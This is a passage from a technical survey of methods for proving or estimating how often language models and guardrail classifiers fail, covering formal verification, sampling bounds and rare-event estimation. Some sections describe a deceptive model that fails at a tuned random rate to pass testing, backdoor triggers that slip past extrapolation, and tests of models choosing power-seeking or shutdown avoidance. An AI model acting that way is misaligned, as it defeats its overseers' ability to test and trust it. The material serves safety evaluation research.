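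After computing the scores, the model applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average information from the tokens. Bounding each weight separately loses the fact that they add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have scores between 0 and 1, so that each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens carry the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, but separate ranges for the weights would allow anything from 5.4 to 14.6. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) avoids this by finding the exact minimum and maximum of the average over all permitted scores. The paper proves that both can always be reached with every score at the top or bottom of its range, and that only about n of the 2ⁿ such combinations for n tokens need checking. The resulting limits are the tightest possible from the ranges of the scores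 alone, and they improved proofs for small image classifiers that use attention.

It still ignores connections among the scores and between the scores and the values being averaged. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that the main difficulty is the product of a varying query with the keys, not the softmax. He also explains that verifying a network one operation at a time loosens the bounds, because the verifier adds up the worst case of each operation even though there may be no single input that is the worst for all of them.

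Ataei's own method analyzes an entire attention head at once, where a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. He proves that halving the size of a small region cuts the method's error to about a quarter. The true movement of the output only halves, so the error becomes negligible by comparison for small regions. In tests on every head of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, his limits were typically 4 to 20 times as tight as linear bounds. But each certificate covers a single head, and GPT-2 small has 144, with other steps in between. Ataei also points out that existing verifiers for attention don't guarantee how loose their limits can be, so a developer who gets a weak result can't tell whether the model or the method caused it.

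### Regions that contain sentences

Even perfectly tight limits are useful only if the region contains the right texts. Verification developed mainly for images, where choosing a region is fairly natural because a slightly altered picture still shows the same thing. In text, most points near the one representing a sentence don't correspond to any sentence, and those that do may correspond to one with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap.

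They studied it in two classification tasks where a missed case could matter legally or medically. One was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, since some new laws require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other was to recognise medical questions. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small two-layer network classified the sentence using 30 numbers. The proofs covered only the small network.

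The table compares four kinds of region for the medical questions. ERAN, a verifier that uses approximate bounds, tried to prove that the network would classify every point in a region as medical. The last column gives the share of automatically altered questions (for example, misspelled or rephrased ones) that fell inside the regions.

| Region | Average volume | Regions proved | Altered questions inside |
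|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube around each question (0.005 in each direction) | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Larger cube around each question (0.05 in each direction) | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each question and its rephrasings | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box around all medical questions, trimmed to exclude others | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 37.1% |

The small cubes were easy to verify but almost useless, since they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered questions. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, so there are far more points where the network could be wrong. The boxes around rephrasings were a better compromise because they contained about as many altered questions as the larger cubes, and ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes as of those cubes. Some of the altered questions came from the same rephrasing program that Casadio and colleagues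 used to build the boxes, so the boxes might contain fewer questions from real users.

Loose bounds caused many of ERAN's failures. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 38% of the larger cubes, compared with ERAN's 5%, and 62% of the boxes around rephrasings. Casadio and colleagues then trained the network against the worst points they could find inside these boxes, which raised Marabou's figure to 82%. Marabou did worse on questions about being a machine, where it proved 12% of the boxes around versions with altered words before such training and 45% after it. The network had two layers, so these results don't show that a complete verifier could handle a transformer.

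### Sentences of different meaning in one region

A verified region can also contain a sentence that should get a different label. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open language model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about being human. If both sentences lie in a region where the classifier is proved to give the label that is correct for the first, it will mislabel the second.

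To measure how often regions contained sentences of the wrong kind, the researchers altered sentences that didn't ask whether the listener was a machine and counted how many fell in regions meant for sentences that did. At most 3 of 3,400 regions (0.09%) contained any. Those three contained 101 of the 40,270 altered sentences, including "You a chump" and "You a liar". None of the regions for medical questions contained a sentence of the wrong kind.

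These figures count only sentences that someone has written or generated, and nobody can list every sentence that falls inside a region. The rephrasings used to build regions weren't always reliable either. Two people judged a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings of questions about being a machine. One thought 78% should keep the original label, and the other thought 70% should. Their agreement on individual sentences was poor, which suggests that the category's boundaries are unclear.

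The consequences of a sentence falling in the wrong region depend on the region's purpose. If a filter blocks everything in a region meant for dangerous requests, a harmless sentence that falls inside it causes a false alarm. If the region is meant to contain only safe requests, a dangerous one that falls inside it would be accepted as proven safe.

### Checking only the last layer

One way to avoid loose bounds is to leave most of the network out of the proof. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) does this for an image classifier. It divides the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a final layer, which uses those numbers to choose among ten labels such as "truck" and "car". The proof covers only the final layer. Requiring it to hold for all possible images would be too strict, because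 most combinations of pixels don't form a meaningful picture. The researchers instead drew a box around the encoder's outputs for images classified as trucks, using the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers.

Their specifications compared the strengths of concepts. For example, whenever the classifier chooses "truck", wheels should be more strongly present than ears. They measured each concept's strength with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They averaged CLIP's outputs for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction for "metallic", and fitted a formula that converts the classifier's 512 numbers into CLIP's. The resulting specification was linear, so an ordinary solver could search the entire box for the worst violation in seconds.

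The tests covered only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images, but the solver still found substantial violations of some, such as the rule that wheels should be more strongly present than coloured eyes in a truck. Violations were smaller in boxes built only from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The conversion to CLIP's numbers accounted for only about 79% of their variation on test images, so some violations may have come from the conversion rather than the classifier.

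Kezins and colleagues applied a similar approach to guardrail classifiers, which decide whether a text is harmful before a chatbot reads or sends it. They trained three, based on GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's BERT. Like a linear probe, each classifier computes a score z = w · h + b and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with the same formula. Here h is the final activation of one token that summarises the text. The region is a box around the activations of 10,000 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic statements about groups of people. A proof would show that the classifier flags every activation in the box.

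If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values of entry i in the box, the lowest score anywhere in it is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The score is lowest when each entry with a positive weight is as small as possible and each entry with a negative weight is as large as possible. In a box, each entry can take its worst value regardless of the others, so adding up these worst cases gives the exact minimum, z_min. Bounds calculated through many layers, by contrast, become loose. For Llama, the calculation means choosing the lower or upper limit for each of 4,096 entries and adding the weighted values. If z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every activation in the box. If it isn't, the classifier misses the point that gives z_min.

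### An empty corner

A box can fail this test even if the classifier correctly labels every text used to build the box. Suppose activations have two entries, and three harmful texts have the activations (1, 0), (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). A classifier with weights (2, −1) and an offset of −1 gives them scores of 1, 1.5 and 1.5. It flags any text with a positive score, so it flags all three.

The box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first entry and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. Its lowest score is

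z_min = min(2, 4) + min(0, −1.5) − 1 = 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5

This occurs at the corner (1, 1.5), which combines the first entry of one text's activation with the second entry of another's. None of the three texts is near it. We can't tell from the box whether an unwritten harmful text has exactly that activation and would get past the classifier, or whether no text produces it.

A box that fits the points more closely may avoid this problem. The three points lie roughly along a slanted line, so we can rotate the box until its long side is parallel to the line from (1, 0) to (2, 1.5). The lowest score in this long, thin box is 1, at the text (1, 0), so the proof now succeeds with the same classifier and texts. Kezins and colleagues also rotate their boxes, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They rotate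 the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged.

Rotation doesn't help as much in 4,096 dimensions. A box there has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, or about 10¹²³³, so 10,000 texts leave nearly all of them empty. The worst corner is also much more extreme than a typical point. Suppose each entry can add anything from −0.01 to 0.01 to the score. If the entries vary independently, their total will usually be within 1 of zero, but at the worst corner it is about −41. A classifier could therefore be right about every real text and still fail the test.

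### Failures that were already among the texts

Kezins and colleagues tested each of the three classifiers with a single box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of similar activations. They used two thresholds per classifier, though for Llama the two were the same. All the boxes failed because, in every configuration, the calculation found a point that the classifier would not flag.

The researchers could not turn these points back into text, because a single activation compresses a whole passage and no known procedure recovers a passage from an arbitrary activation. To check whether the failures were real, they ran the classifiers on the 10,000 texts they had used to build the boxes. The lowest scores were 0.070 on BERT, 0.002 on GPT-2 and 0.003 on Llama. These were below the lowest thresholds the researchers used, which were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80, so the classifiers missed real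 harmful texts.

This answers the question about artefacts for the single boxes, but it makes the proof less informative. A box around all the texts includes the ones the classifier misses, so the test was bound to fail if any of them scored below the threshold. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same weakness and produced examples that a developer could read. Checking a box built only from texts the classifier gets right would be more informative about unseen texts, although any failure could again come from an empty corner of the box.

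The boxes also missed many harmful texts. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the 100 held-out toxic texts, while Llama's contained 23%. Splitting Llama's box into smaller ones raised its share only to 28% and included more harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model's representations of harm are widely spread.

Some of the difference between the models follows from the number of dimensions alone. Each box was built from 9,900 texts. For any one entry, a new text from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of those texts, and one such entry is enough to put it outside the box. If the entries are independent, a new text has about an 86% chance of being inside a box with 768 dimensions, the number in the smallest GPT-2, and about a 44% chance with Llama's 4,096. More than half of new texts would then fall outside Llama's box even though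 they come from the same source. GPT-2's result is close to the predicted 86%. Llama's is well below the predicted 44%, so its representations may be harder to enclose for other reasons too.

### Bell curves in place of boxes

Kezins and colleagues also tried a description of the region without hard edges. A Gaussian mixture represents the harmful activations as one or more clouds, each densest at its centre and thinning out in a bell-shaped curve. Each cloud k has a weight πₖ, the share of activations that belong to it. Because the classifier's score is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, the scores within a cloud also follow a bell curve, with some mean mₖ and standard deviation sₖ. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is then

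P = Σ πₖ × [1 − Φ((t − mₖ) / sₖ)]

where t is the threshold, expressed as a score before conversion to the 0–1 scale, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to t = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Suppose three quarters of the activations belong to a cloud whose scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the rest to a cloud with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The classifier flags 79% of the first cloud and 42% of the second, so P is about 70%.

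The table gives the results and each classifier's performance on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts. The numbers of harmless texts flagged follow from the study's accuracy figures. For BERT and GPT-2, the higher threshold is the "optimal" one, which best balances missed cases against false alarms. The lower threshold is the largest value that still catches all 100 harmful texts. For Llama, 0.80 meets both criteria.

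| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Share of the mixture certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

At the optimal thresholds, the certified shares are 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reaches 100% at the lower threshold, but it then flags more than half of the harmless texts, which would make it unusable in most products.

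The certified shares also disagree with the test results. For Llama, the mixture predicts that the classifier misses a fifth of harmful activations. If a fifth of toxic texts scored below 0.80, the chance that none of 100 randomly chosen ones did would be about 2 in 10 billion. For BERT, the certified share is 55%, but the test found 86%. Most likely, the activations don't follow the fitted bell curves closely. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues could fit only a simplified mixture that ignores how entries vary together, which can make the predicted spread of scores wrong. The formula for P is exact for the mixture, but a developer needs to know the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would estimate that share without assuming bell curves.

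Even a successful proof would have covered only the last layer, so it couldn't show that the rest of the model turns a new harmful text into an activation inside the region. It would also have covered only toxicity of the kind in ToxiGen. Kezins and colleagues note that harms missing from the collection, such as help with chemical weapons, get no certificate.

### A space trained to separate right verdicts from wrong ones

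Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to produce activations in which regions are easy to draw. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to produce a space where drawing them is easier. Their method checks robot plans against rules such as "Yield to pedestrians". A plan is a short program written by a language model, with commands to move, stop or look for pedestrians.

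To build the space, they first collected 400 examples as follows:

1. A second language model, the interpreter, read a plan and a rule, decided whether the plan followed the rule, and gave a reason.
2. A program converted the plan into a diagram of states and transitions. A model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through such a diagram, tested it against a version of the rule in formal logic.
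3. Yang and colleagues labelled the example by whether the interpreter and the model checker agreed.

They then used a standard text-embedding model to turn each plan and the interpreter's reason into a list of 1,536 numbers. They trained the small network to compress this list to ten numbers and to separate the agreements from the disagreements with a flat boundary. For a new plan, the interpreter gives its verdict and the network places the result in the space. If it falls on the disagreement side, the system reverses the verdict.

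The two sides are labeled "safe" and "unsafe" according to whether the interpreter's verdict is correct, not whether the plan is safe. A plan that drives into a pedestrian counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly classifies it as breaking the rule. In one example, the interpreter wrongly classified a plan for crossing an intersection as failing to avoid pedestrians. This verdict fell on the "unsafe" side, and the system reversed it with a stated confidence of 97.1%. The model checker confirmed that the plan followed the rule.

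The system calculates this confidence from 400 further examples. It measures the distance from the new point to the centre of the nearer group, finds all the examples within that distance of the centre, and reports the share that belong to the group. If 200 examples lie at least as close to the centre as the new point, and 195 of them belong to the group, the reported confidence is 97.5%.

That figure can mislead for a point at the edge of a group, because the formula averages over all the examples closer to the centre, including those unlike the new point. If the 190 examples closest to the centre all belong to the group but only five of the ten furthest do, the examples most like the new point suggest a confidence nearer 50%. The formula also makes no allowance for chance in the sample of 400, so the "probabilistic guarantee" is an estimate, not a bound.

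The verdicts nevertheless matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time for a driving simulator and a similar ground robot, and at least 90% of the time for a walking robot and a drone, with 200 combinations of plan and rule for each. The method's advantage is that nobody has to translate each new rule into formal logic. It doesn't save computing time, because the model checker takes less than a tenth of a second per plan.

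Yang and colleagues base their confidence figures on 400 examples and assume that new cases come from the same source. Those examples came from the driving simulator, so the assumption doesn't hold for the walking robot or the drone. The researchers report that the points for these robots were distributed much like the simulator's, probably because the space mainly reflects how the interpreter reasons. They say developers would have to collect new examples and retrain the network for rules in fields other than robotics and planning, such as medicine or finance.

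## What can sampling say about outputs that were never observed?

A developer can put a valid limit on a model's failure rate without assuming anything about its activations. They draw prompts at random from a fixed source, run the model on them and have the oracle judge the answers. The limit then applies to the failure rate across the group of all answers the model would give to prompts from that source, including answers that were never sampled.

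### A limit from clean trials

If the model fails on a share p of prompts from the source, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. A developer who sees 300 clean trials can therefore conclude that either the failure rate is below 1% or something with at most a 5% chance has happened. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the limit for any number of trials:

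(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When p is 5%, the same formula gives 59, the number of harmless cases a developer needs before trusting an alarm threshold.

A million trials without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the expected number of failures below one, the developer would need three billion clean trials, three times the number of uses they want to protect.

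The 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct limit. If many developers tested models this way, at most 5% of their limits would be too low, but nobody could tell which ones. The limit will also be too low if the oracle misses failures. If it recognises only half of them, the correct limit is 6/n.

When some trials fail, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies to harmful answers. The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing as many, or more. Two failures in 1,000 trials give an interval from 0.02% to 0.72%. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n,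 because the method allots only half of the 5% chance of error to the upper end.

Nazeri and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on how a developer samples the answers. They sampled answers to one prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how often the sampling program picks less likely tokens. At 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four. An interval calculated at one temperature therefore doesn't establish how often harmful answers occur at the other.

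### The chance of a failure in further use

If a single failure would be a disaster, a developer needs to know how likely it is that there will be any. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger calculated this from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before testing. Let q be the chance that one trial is clean. After n clean trials, the probability that m further trials are also clean is

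∫₀¹ qⁿ⁺ᵐ dq ÷ ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

so the probability of at least one failure is m/(n + m + 1). After a million clean trials, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 uses, 50% for the next million and 99.9% for the next billion.

These figures depend on the prior, so they are estimates rather than proven bounds. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million is only one in a million before testing. A developer with good reason to expect a safer model could use a different prior and get a lower estimate, but that estimate would be only as reliable as the reason for choosing the prior.

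The risk is lower if the system can survive one failure but not several. With the same prior, the chance of two or more failures in those 10,000 uses is about 0.01%.

Hubinger also considered a deceptive model that can't tell testing from use. Such a model could fail at random, at whatever rate gives it the best chance of passing every test and then failing in use. With a million tests and 10,000 uses, that rate is about one in a million. The model then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it has about a 1% chance of failing in use, almost the same as under the uniform prior.

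### When use differs from testing

All these calculations assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts and are independent of one another. Neither is true when an attacker keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

A limit can still carry over if the developer knows how much the prompts in use differ from those in testing. If no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, and the limit after n clean trials becomes about 3k/n. For example, if some prompts are up to 1,000 times as common in use, a million clean trials show only that the failure rate in use is below about 0.3%. If a prompt that appears in use could never have appeared in testing, k is infinite and testing gives no limit. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is an example of this case.

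To detect deceptive models, Wu and Hilton suggest testing instead on a source wide enough to give every possible prompt at least a tiny probability. They note that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model couldn't cause one by accident on a strange input. With such a wide source, k would be enormous, so a developer would have to show a failure rate in testing far too small for ordinary sampling to measure.

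### Making rare failures common

Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate such small probabilities. They used small transformers that always output the highest-scoring token, and counted an output as a "failure" if it was a particular target token. They defined eight sources of prompts, such as random Spanish tokens, or capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:", with each token drawn independently. By running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per source, they found target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

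Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different source where the failure is common and then corrects for the change:

P(failure) = average over the new source of [p(x)/q(x) if x fails, 0 otherwise]

Here p(x) is the probability of prompt x in the original source and q(x) is its probability in the new one. Suppose each failing prompt is 100,000 times as likely in the new source as in the original, and 100 of 1,000 draws from the new source fail. Each failure counts as 0.00001, so the estimated failure rate for the original source is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

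The methods differ in how they choose the new source. The first uses gradients to calculate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score on average. It makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws new prompts and repeats the calculation. Because it treats positions separately, it can overlook a target that wins only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favoring prompts that give the target a high score. It proposes changes using a technique from the GCG attack.

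Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many runs. But a single run can give an estimate that is far too low, or zero if it finds no failing prompt, so the result does not bound the true value. The developer also has to know the exact probability of every prompt in the original source, and nobody knows this for real users' prompts.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

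Importance sampling has to find failures, so it can work no better than its search for them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but someone who understands what the model computes can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

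They therefore also tried methods that don't require observing a failure. The simplest subtracts the highest score from the target's score on ordinary prompts and fits a bell curve to the differences. If the differences average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest score only when the difference reaches zero, five standard deviations above the average. Under the bell curve, the probability of this is about three in 10 million.

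Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. It runs the model on n ordinary prompts and records the activation from which the model computes its final scores.
2. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and finds the shortest step from the average activation that would make the target win.
3. It splits each activation into a part along that step and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated.
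4. It combines every first part with every remainder and reports the share of combinations in which the target wins.

65,536 activations give about 4.3 billion combinations. A target that wins once in 100 million prompts would almost certainly be missing from the sample, but it could win in about 43 of the combinations.

The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that. For example, if the first part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the remainder is its square, the two are uncorrelated. But in two ninths of cases, recombining them would pair a first part of 0 with a remainder of 1, a pair that never occurs.

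In Wu and Hilton's tests, both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. The bell-curve method barely beat giving the same estimate for every token. Token-by-token importance sampling worked best on smaller models, and the random-walk version worked best on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

However, the ranking depends on an adjustment that developers couldn't make in practice. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's measure of error infinite, so they corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real deployment. They devised a measure that stays finite at zero and used it to compare the uncorrected estimates. Importance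 sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an activation has to pass seven levels for the model to output the target, and a tenth of those that reach each level pass it, the overall probability is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. A modest sample is enough to estimate each fraction.

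The method first fits a distribution to ordinary activations, using one that produces extreme values more often than a bell curve would. It draws artificial activations from this distribution and measures how close each comes to making the target score highest. It discards those below a chosen level, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level. It then raises the level and repeats until the target scores highest, and multiplies together the shares that passed at each level.

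On a measure that treats over- and underestimates about equally, this method did better than all the earlier ones on the models with one and four layers, and tied with QLD on the model with two. On a measure that heavily penalises underestimates, QLD did better because its estimates are usually too high. A developer who worries mainly about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate overall on the first measure. Some of the reference probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a typical error of nearly 50%.

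Parulekar and Liu say that their method gives diagnostic evidence and doesn't certify safety. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the extreme region that matters, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any text, which is also a problem for proofs about regions. The tests cover only single tokens and prompts of unrelated tokens, on models with at most four layers. A developer worried about one token could just block it.

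The Alignment Research Center has continued to look for ways to make estimates without sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work in which Hilton, Christiano and others approximate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. This can be more accurate than sampling, including for rare events, but the networks they tested had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Nobody has shown that the method works on a trained language model.

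A method by Angell and colleagues (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. It samples answers from versions of the model whose activations have been pushed towards unsafe behaviour, then uses importance sampling to correct the count. The method covers whole answers instead of single tokens, but its result is still an estimate.

### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

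Jones and colleagues also study full-sized models and whole answers, but they extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. For each query, they measure its elicitation probability, the probability p that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They convert this to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of queries. The justification is extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. They assume the pattern called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight.

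For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again, so the forecast is 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. About 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using the highest ones.

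Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

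A forecast for the riskiest query doesn't measure the total risk. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of only 0.001%, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer will be harmful. Jones and colleagues forecast the total risk separately, using the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities.

All these forecasts assume that the pattern among the riskiest test queries continues beyond them, but a backdoor could violate that assumption. If one query in 50,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, and the ten highest scores will then come from queries unrelated to the backdoor. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Nazeri and colleagues classify these forecasts, like Wu and Hilton's results, as estimates without theoretical guarantees.

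### Certificates for a chosen distribution of prompts

A developer can get a proven bound on whole answers by defining a source of prompts exactly and applying the Clopper-Pearson interval to samples from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. It treats the model as a black box because proofs that follow a network's internal calculations don't scale to current models, and companies often keep the weights private.

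A Lumos program builds prompts from a graph, a set of items with links between them. To test conversations, the items can be harmful questions, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program picks a question at random, follows links to two more and asks the model all three in turn. A judge, such as another language model, decides whether every answer was safe. After many conversations, the program calculates an interval for the probability that a conversation generated this way is safe throughout. The program can also choose the next question based on whether the model has just refused, which simulates an attacker who adapts by a fixed rule. The interval does not apply to a person who adapts in some other way.

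The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the judge and other tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. The bound then holds for the judge's verdicts at the stated confidence, but the judge can still be wrong about the answers.

Their driving test used two small open models that read images, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. A program chose the contents of each scene, and a simulator turned them into a picture. The models then answered one of three questions: whether a right turn was possible, whether the car needed to stop, or whether a building blocked the route. The table gives the paper's 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each based on 200 scenes.

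| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Stopping | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Stopping | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Building in the way | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Building in the way | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in rain, and describe at least 90% of its responses as incorrect and unsafe. The interval supports "incorrect", but the danger is less obvious because the road was clear in every scene. The correct answer was therefore always "yes", and the model erred by rejecting a turn that was possible. In one example, it advised against turning because of poor visibility. LLaVA made a more obviously dangerous error about stopping when it answered that the road was clear in a scene with a barrier in plain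 view.

The correct answer to the right-turn question was always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on it without using the image. The certificates also cover only scenes from this simulator, with one fixed wording for each question, so they don't apply to real photographs or to driving at night. If each of the 12 intervals had exactly a 5% chance of missing the true value, and the errors were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one missed it.

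Lumos can also combine sampling over prompts with a proof for each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues built ten sources of prompts designed to make a model reveal a private email address, and drew 50 prompts from each. For every prompt, the BEAVER system calculated proven limits on the probability of a safe answer. Averaged over the ten sources, the 95% intervals were 39–90% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 52–76% for a Qwen model with 4 billion. When the researchers instead drew a single answer to each prompt, the interval was 94–99% for both models. They attribute the difference to the sampling settings, because single answers show how a model behaves under its default settings, while BEAVER's limits cover all the answers it could generate.

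## Can every possible answer to one prompt be bounded?

Sampling estimates the chance of a harmful answer by counting how many sampled answers are harmful. For a single prompt, a developer who can run the model can instead calculate a lower and an upper bound on the chance of an acceptable answer, using the exact probability that each forward pass gives for every possible next token. These bounds cover every answer the model could give, and an unlucky sample can't make them wrong.

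### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one possible next token. A path ends when the model produces the end token. Each node is an opening, such as "I can't help", and every answer with that opening lies beyond it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out that two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree and differ only in how they distribute probability over it.

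Each node represents the group of answers that start with the same words. The group's total probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to the node, provided the model always stops eventually.

### Bounds from a partly explored tree

BEAVER, the system that Wadhwa and colleagues built, keeps a list of unresolved nodes. At first the list contains only the root. The program then repeats three steps:

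1. It picks the most probable unresolved node.
2. If the node is an unfinished answer, it runs one forward pass and replaces the node with its branches.
3. If the node is a finished answer, it asks the oracle for a verdict and adds the node's probability to a total for safe answers or a total for unsafe ones.

"Safe" here means only that the answer meets the specification. The program can stop at any time and report

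lower bound on P(safe) = probability judged safe so far

upper bound on P(safe) = 1 − probability judged unsafe so far

Counting every unresolved answer as unsafe gives the lower bound, and counting every one as safe gives the upper bound, so the true value must lie between them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what street a woman called Anna lives on, and the oracle rejects any answer containing the street's name, "Elm". Each word counts as one token here, to keep the tree small. The first forward pass gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70, "Elm" 0.20 and all other first words 0.10 in total. The second gives a probability of 0.90 that the model stops after "Sorry", and the third gives a probability of 0.50 that it stops after "Elm".

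| Answers | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" and nothing else | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | Safe |
| "Sorry" followed by more words | 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 | Unresolved |
| "Elm" and nothing else | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | Unsafe |
| "Elm" followed by more words | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | Unresolved |
| Any other first word | 0.10 | Unresolved |

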